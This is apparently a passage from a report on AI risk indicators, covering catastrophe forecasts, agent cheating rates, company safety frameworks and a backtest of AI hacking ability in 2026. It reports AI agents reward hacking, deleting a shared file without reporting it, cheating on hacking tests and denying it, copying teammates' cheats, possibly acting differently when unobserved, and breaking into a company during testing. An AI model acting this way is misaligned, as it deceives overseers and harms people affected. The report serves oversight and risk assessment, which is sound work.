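| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AIRO's estimate of the risk within twelve months was 0.01%. Its four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The dashboard also covers smaller harms, such as human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents, some with thresholds that either deaths or economic damage can meet.

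The estimate depends as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who makes the forecast. When the institute asked the human panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. If such an event does occur, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, about fifty times their figure for the larger catastrophe by 2030. A row labelled "probability of AI catastrophe" is therefore meaningless unless it states how many deaths or dollars of damage count as a catastrophe.

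#### How accurate are the AI forecasters?

AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is well within what chance could produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

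Forecasts of rare disasters are different because outcomes provide almost no feedback on them. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.000025 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecast is four times the first. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more fundamentally that extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that we can't use experience to estimate its probability. That is a good reason to distrust the precision of an estimate like 0.47%, but decision-makers still have to choose a level of caution, and any choice implies some rough probability.

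AI forecasters also have a known weakness with growth that may suddenly stop. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), models forecast simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health intervention. More capable models extrapolated the growth further and did worse, but they did better when the growth before the crash was linear. Yes-or-no questions hid the problem in forecasts of a strategy game, where stronger models improved on those questions even as their long-range forecasts of quantities got worse. The same failure appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

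AI progress might be another case where a fast growth trend breaks, and AIRO's models would then overestimate it. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. Because AIRO's figure could be too high or too low, a table's owner can't simply adjust it in one direction.

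AIRO's conditional forecasts need particular caution. Each model's probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42 when the forecast was conditioned on the capability index reaching the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast for March 2027. That would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander notes that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested this about a year earlier.

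#### Agreement between models

Similar answers from four models should not be counted as four independent estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts.

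AIRO's models do their own research, so they may depend less on memory, but they can all find the same surveys online, along with the capability scores and incident reports that fill the table's other rows. Updating a probability on both AIRO and those rows would count the same evidence twice. It is better to show AIRO's result beside the table's total, as a second opinion. If the two differ widely, the models' written justifications may show which assumption explains the gap.

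### Cheating rates for each model

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, which keeps its measures separate. It covers 17 benchmarks, with a separate report for each model. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score. The benchmark runs agents through 25 ordinary work scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat.

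*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
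| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences in behaviour. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model has a specific flaw that its developer might fix, while the second is unpredictable. A table should therefore show the score for the worst scenario as well as the average.

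Combining rates across models raises a similar choice. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 90% of the world's agent work and Gemini 3.8 Flash did 10%, about 7% of runs would involve cheating, whereas the unweighted average of the two models' rates is about 32%. A government that wants to estimate total harm needs the figure weighted by use, while a company choosing a model needs the separate rates.

Even the weighted figure assumes that agents act separately. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". At a rate of 0.8% per run, a hundred independent runs have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat. If those agents share a workspace, that cheat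 could spread, so teams of agents need their own row.

Low cheating rates on office tasks also may not carry over to other work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. The argument for tracking small cheats is that they might warn of larger ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites research from August in which Anthropic again found that learning to cheat in training led models to more serious misbehaviour. That finding supports using a high rate as a warning, but it is weaker support for treating a low rate as proof of safety, partly because models may behave differently when tested.

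### How often to read each row

The right interval depends on how quickly a row can change and how much its reading costs. The wait between readings also uses up lead time. A reasonable schedule for a developer would be:

| Row | When to read it |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Partway through training, before internal use, before release, and again when better tools appear |
| Incidents and near misses | Log them as they happen and review the total monthly |
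| Planted sabotage attempts | Monthly, and after any change to the monitoring |
| Laboratory trials | When a test score crosses its threshold, or much stronger models appear |
| Expert forecasts | Once or twice a year, and after a major surprise |

More frequent readings aren't always more informative. Kauk asked each model the same question five times and measured how reliably the answers distinguished one model from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A single run scored 0.54 and the average of five scored 0.85. AIRO's method differs, but a small change from week to week could easily be noise. A monthly average would be a safer guide to the trend.

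Each reading also needs an expiry date. Once that date passes, the owner should mark the row "unknown" rather than leave the old figure in place.

### Replacing a worn-out test

Saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart, can come quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

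If the scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, they took about nine months to go from 10% to 90%, the range in which a test is most informative. If a replacement takes six months to build, work on it would have to start when the best score was only about 34% for it to be ready by the time scores reached 90%.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing bugs in real software, failed in a different way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty grading lowers them, so a score can be wrong in either direction. If a tenth of the problems rejected every correct answer, even a perfect model would score only 90%, and readers might mistake the benchmark's limit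 for a plateau in ability. Owners should check a sample of failures by hand well before a score nears 100%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't leak into training data.

To keep the trend unbroken, the owner runs the old and new tests on the same models, with the same tools and number of attempts. Suppose three models give these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
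|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 75% | 33% |
| C | 85% | 48% |

The new test is about 40 percentage points harder, but adding 40 points to later scores won't work, because a model that scored 70% on the new test would get 110% on the old one. The S-shaped curves behind the time horizon and the capability index suggest using log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

For all three models, the log-odds of the score are about 1.8 higher on the old test than on the new one. Adding 1.8 to the log-odds of a 70% score on the new test converts it to 93% on the old test, and subtracting 1.8 converts the old test's 80% threshold to about 40% on the new one.

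The method needs models that score in the middle range on both tests, so the owner has to run the comparison before the old test saturates and keep access to some older models. The models also must not have seen the answers. If the difference in log-odds varies widely from model to model, the tests are measuring different skills, and the owner should show a break in the trend and work out a new threshold from the harm scenario.

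AIRO has the same problem when a new model enters its ensemble. Suppose its four forecasts for 2050 were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model that forecast 7% replaced the lowest forecaster, the median would rise to 7% even though nothing in the world had changed. Running the old and new ensembles side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the rise came from the replacement.

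### Recording changes

Every change to a row needs a dated entry with the old version, the new version, the reason and the person who approved it. When a test changes, the entry should also give the same model's score on both versions. For example, the 97.6% score on FrontierMath came from a revised version of Tier 4, so the earlier 5% score may not be on identical problems.

Some organisations already publish parts of such a record. Gray Swan has a dated changelog. Anthropic lists the versions of its safety framework with their effective dates and marked-up changes, and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The company also archives former safety goals in their original wording. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal on finding jailbreaks as it was set in February, with its January 2027 target and its completion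 in October 2026. Outsiders can therefore check whether the company made a goal easier before declaring it met.

Readings need the same treatment. When an owner corrects an old figure, for example because someone discovers an earlier incident, the original should stay beside the correction. Anyone who later reviews a decision to release a model needs to know what the table showed at the time.

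## From a threshold crossing to a deployment decision

A warning achieves little if the people who receive it can dismiss it. OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed one on 27 June 2026, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer therefore needs to settle in advance who confirms a reading, who may object, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

### Who does what, and by when

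Suppose the imaginary developer in the specimen table has a new model that breaks into six of ten simulated networks, which is above the threshold of five. A workable procedure might be:

| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report the crossing and put the release on hold | Head of model testing | Day 1 |
| Repeat the test and check the grading | Testers who did not build the model | Day 7 |
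| Submit objections in writing | Any employee or outside reviewer | Day 14 |
| Choose a response and give reasons | Chief executive and risk officer, who must both agree | Day 21 |
| Confirm or reverse the decision | Committee of the board | Day 28 |

The hold comes first because otherwise any doubt about the reading would be an excuse to release. The second team looks for errors in both directions, since faulty grading can overstate a model's capabilities and weak elicitation can understate them. If the chief executive and the risk officer can't agree by day 21, the hold continues, so that nobody can get the model released by stalling.

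Most companies have written down only part of such a procedure. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Ten scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented such a post in detail. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

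At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the final decision and may do so without the group's participation, so the group is least useful when the two seriously disagree. A committee of the board can reverse the leaders' decision.

### What the options leave uncovered

A developer can respond to a crossing in several ways, each of which deals with only some dangers:

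| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| General release with stronger safeguards | Misuse by the public | New jailbreaks, and harm inside the company |
| Release to approved users only | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Theft of the model, sabotage, and faster AI research |
| Pause in training or use | Harm from the model concerned | Harm from older models and from other developers |

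The response should depend on which indicator crossed its threshold. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the danger that it could help amateurs make a weapon, but still leaves it where it could sabotage AI research.

Anthropic combined two of these responses on 9 November 2026, when it released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. A vaccine researcher with access to Mythos can therefore ask questions that Fable might refuse. Vetting applicants also becomes a safeguard, so the table needs a control indicator for it, such as how quickly the company detects and closes a misused approved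 account.

These options also differ in whether a developer can undo them. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers if a later reading is worse, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight release therefore requires stronger evidence than hosted access does.

### Why internal use needs its own gate

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company that formally checks a model only at release has already accepted, without deciding to, the risk of using it internally.

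The risk from using a model internally can be larger than the risk from external use. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that models working inside an AI company might be able to influence how it trains their successors and manipulate the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe.

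Insiders are also a risk, because internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would stop even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

The internal gate therefore needs different rows from the release gate. Jailbreak resistance matters most before release. Before internal use, the important readings are how often monitoring catches planted sabotage, how well the company has secured the model against theft, and whether the model behaves differently when there are signs that no one is watching. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes a similar division. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and adds protection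 against large-scale misuse for external release.

Even an internal gate would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months later, proposes an earlier check that would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

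### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 framework with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as SaferAI's assessment describes them. Google DeepMind has since added lower capability levels.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon; help with novel ones; misaligned AI in sensitive roles; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels of several abilities | "Critical capability levels" in several areas |
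| Response | Maintain named safeguards, carry out security and monitoring projects, publish risk reports | Safeguards at High; halt further development at Critical | Recommended security levels, and other measures chosen case by case |
| Competitors' conduct | Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations only if confident that others do | OpenAI may judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practice | The company may weigh how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose |
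| Outside review | Outside experts review some risk reports | Security audits, and tests of safeguards when OpenAI thinks them necessary | Optional and advisory |

The companies also disagree about when the same danger becomes serious. For automated research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI's top level requires producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". A company whose progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's, and nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell whether the company had crossed Google DeepMind's.

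Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. This is a demanding standard because growth compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

### Anthropic's 2026 overhaul

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable and to pause training if it couldn't. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other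 companies don't.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The policy change also weakened the case for asking other companies to bind themselves, since the company that had gone furthest in doing so had backed out.

Anthropic replies that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models.

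This argument holds only if a pause would increase the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the risk from the careful developer. Suppose the careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 4. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 5% to 4%. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rivals' contribution rises by more than 1 point, for example because they no longer feel pressure to match the careful company's safeguards. That could happen, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

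According to SaferAI's assessment, Anthropic had also said under the old policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous ability without equivalent protection. The overhaul changed the default, so the stricter standard now binds Anthropic only if it is confident that other developers are careful.

In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. In its risk reports, it discusses whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. According to Anthropic's revision log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, gained the power in April 2026 to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

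The research institute GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. SaferAI credits Anthropic for explaining itself at length. By contrast, when xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, without a clear justification.

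### What the law requires of thresholds

The European Union and California both leave developers to set their own danger levels. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Under the code, they are to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead with the model only if they judge the risk acceptable by their own criteria.

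California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, what they do when a model reaches one, and how they manage the risk from internal use. If a developer changes its framework materially, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This penalty gives companies a reason to make only vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that anyone broke them. The fine is also far smaller than the $200 million that a needless delay costs in the earlier example, so a company in that position would save money by breaking its commitment.

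The European approach makes it harder for companies to keep thresholds vague, because the tiers must be measurable and regulators can ask companies for their reasoning. But the company still chooses the tiers, so a regulator that wants to limit total risk would have to set its own tolerance.

### How well the frameworks promise to watch the readings

None of this works unless someone measures the indicators. Judging by SaferAI's assessment, company frameworks make stronger commitments to monitoring risk indicators than to monitoring whether safeguards still work. Scores for monitoring risk indicators ranged from 0% for Cohere to 64% for Anthropic. For monitoring safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the highest score at 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

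The companies' commitments on how often to test are uneven. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified intervals in both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because they made no real commitment to a schedule.

No company set a measurable minimum for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without one, a developer can find that its defences have weakened and still have no rule requiring it to respond.

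Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps if they chose to. But SaferAI scored what companies promised, and they may do more or less than that. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, from the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy and don't reflect the overhaul.

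### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

#### Biology

Anthropic already applies safeguards against its models helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Its higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

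Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on demanding scientific tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

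Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have led to a different decision. The time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility remained poor, and the threshold doesn't specify which measurement matters more. If feasibility is the main obstacle, Anthropic could make it the row in the indicator table, with an alert at, say, 4 out of 10 and a danger level at 6. Without such numbers, each model can pass because it is only a modest improvement on the last.

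Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump before it happened. An alert threshold alone can't solve that problem, because a model could go from 3 to 8 in one generation and skip the alert level. The developer would have to finish running and grading the test before anyone, including its own staff, used the model widely.

#### Automated research

The system card for Mythos 5.2, the report on its safety tests, did not treat the automated-research threshold as met. Mowshowitz objected strongly, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A day after the release, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

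The two positions may be compatible if the system card described what Mythos 5.2 could do and the filing described where the company was heading. But the policy's wording is "observe or expect", so an expectation alone had always been enough. That leaves the question of when Anthropic began to expect a doubling, which outsiders can't check as they could a measurement. In February, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

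Counting an expected doubling is still sensible, because it gives a company time to prepare. A clearer rule would make an expected doubling the alert, which starts the security and monitoring work, and an observed doubling the danger level, by which that work must be finished.

#### The pretraining delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He attributed the delay to a new, higher standard for alignment and for the security of the model's weights, and said that no incident caused it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

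In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project report that their model suggests the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. They think this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the progress still happens because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

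A short wait that recurs with every model could have more effect than a single pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that this wait, if it applied to every model as AI takes over research, would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain.

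Days of delay are also an incomplete measure of the pretraining decision, because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. The decision will have been worthwhile if the next model is much harder to steal. Amodei said the delay could go on "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A control indicator with a published minimum would let others judge whether the company should be satisfied.

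### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI proposed a way for companies to slow down together. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would move over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick.

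In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism has some force, because a company could pass every threshold on schedule if the limits can move and companies judge their own safeguards. Under OpenAI's existing framework, the company is supposed to have safeguards in place at each level of danger.

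The proposal's new element is agreement between companies. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments because it feared that others would carry on, and a shared limit would remove that reason. But each company would need to know that the others were complying, which would require a common test run by someone independent. The proposal would also need to specify who decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The agreement would add little if each company decided for itself, but it could be much stronger than any current framework if a regulator or an independent body decided.

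Amodei supports a similar approach through legislation. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap avoids the need to judge how dangerous each model is, but it would slow harmless research too.

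### Fixed triggers or judgement?

The case for a fixed trigger is that people make worse decisions under pressure than in advance. By the time a model is ready, a company has spent a lot of money on it, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release its own. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. If the company has committed to a rule earlier, a cautious employee can cite it. The rule also makes any retreat visible, because the company has to break or rewrite it rather than quietly reinterpret the evidence.

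The pressure doesn't always push towards release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. The delay also shows judgement leading to more caution than a rule required, since no published trigger forced it. But investors' reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a two-year one.

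The case for judgement is that a rule is only as good as the measurement it relies on. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving the tests. This technically broke the policy, although the results were probably more reliable. The policy also called for tests that would give warning before a sixfold increase in effective scale. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict that margin with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates. A company that followed such rules strictly might halt for no good reason, or continue because its model had passed a poor test.

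Rules can also make people work on the wrong thing. If a release depends on one jailbreak test, the safety team has an incentive to improve that test's result even when a different weakness is more dangerous.

A government deciding whether a model can be deployed would still need to use judgement. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving governments this power but thinks contested judgement calls will be hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland still prefers government decisions to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

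Automatic rules and judgement can be combined. A crossing should automatically trigger inexpensive precautions, a temporary hold and a decision by named people before a deadline. Judgement is more useful for choosing what to do next. Leaders should be free to be stricter than the rule at any time, as Anthropic says it is. They should be more lenient only with the consent of someone who has no stake in the release, and they should publish their reasons.

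The number of such waivers is worth tracking in the table, because a company that grants one at almost every threshold crossing has either set its thresholds too low or stopped following them.

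## A table tested on the past: AI hacking ability in 2026

Backtesting an indicator table means applying it to a period whose outcome is known, to check whether it would give useful warning. AI-enabled cyberattack suits this because testers and developers published dated measurements throughout 2026. At the start of the year, no publicly released model could finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into a well-secured one in every completed run.

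### Rules fixed before the record

The backtest covers 1 November 2025 to 4 December 2026. The harm that matters most is a catastrophic cyberattack, but none has happened. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still only forecasting attacks on critical infrastructure using AI, which it expected within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). The backtest therefore checks for early warning of a different event, the general release of a model that can break into a well-secured company network without human help. A table could predict that release well and still be a poor guide to whether a catastrophe will follow.

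An alarm is on time if it comes at least six months before the release, late if it comes any later, and false if no such release follows within a year. Six months is the response time in the earlier threshold examples.

Each row has three thresholds. The main one is met by the first good evidence that AI can do what the row describes. An easier one needs only a partial sign, and a harder one needs evidence that the ability is reliable or the problem widespread. For refusals, where a low reading is bad, the main threshold is 90%, taken from the minimum for monitoring in the specimen table.

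| Measure | Easier to trigger | Main threshold | Harder to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A model averages half the steps | A model finishes one at least once | A model breaks into a well-secured one in most runs |
| Cost per successful run | Under twice a human expert's fee | Under the fee | Under a tenth of the fee |
| OpenAI's own cyber rating | "High" | OpenAI can't rule out "Critical" | OpenAI confirms "Critical" |
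| Jailbreak attempts that OpenAI's newest model refuses | Under 95% | Under 90% | Under 75% |
| Reported attacks | AI helped with any part | AI did most of the work | An official agency reports a general rise |

Only OpenAI's rating levels existed before the record began. The other thresholds were chosen by someone who already knew how 2026 turned out, and people with hindsight tend to choose levels that work, even when they follow a rule. Trying three settings reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the rows were also chosen afterwards. A table written in 2025 might have tracked AI-written phishing emails and missed most of what follows.

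### Breaking into simulated networks

The AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview crossed the main threshold by becoming the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether Opus 4.6 had already crossed the easier threshold depends on rounding, because *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives its average as 15.6 steps, just under half.

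In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The second range is clearer evidence of improvement, because no model had finished it before. Both versions had the same name, so an owner who updated this row only when a new model came out would have missed the change.

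AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the NCSC. The range follows many standard defensive practices, and its designers did not plant a weak route for models to find. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions.

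Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could get them to do. The network had automated defences but no security team to respond to an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. This makes the result weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside, but it probably doesn't explain the jump since April, because The Last Ones also starts from inside the network.

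GPT-5.6 Sol's zero is the easiest reading to misinterpret, because failure on the hardest range is weak evidence that a model is safe. Sol had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so it could attack a real company even though it couldn't beat the range. Real networks are often easier targets than a carefully secured simulation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models got in by basic means in most of the summer's incidents during testing.

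The length of hacking task that models can complete would have made a worse row. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. An owner who wanted six months' notice would have set the alert threshold at 59% of the danger level using the first figure and 41% using the second. That spring's models then exceeded both trends and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.

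### The price of a successful attack

Bowley estimated in April that a successful run of The Last Ones with Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, counting the failed attempts. A human expert would have cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. The price had crossed the easier threshold but not the main one. If the newer version cost the same per run, its higher success rate halved the cost of a successful run to between $1,450 and $1,750, and the price crossed the main threshold in May.

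These figures are rough. If the expert needs 20 hours, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model in April. AISI's later paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at $85. Even if Mythos cost five times as much per run, a success would have cost about $1,400 in April. The row may therefore have crossed its main threshold a month earlier, though the alarm would still have been late.

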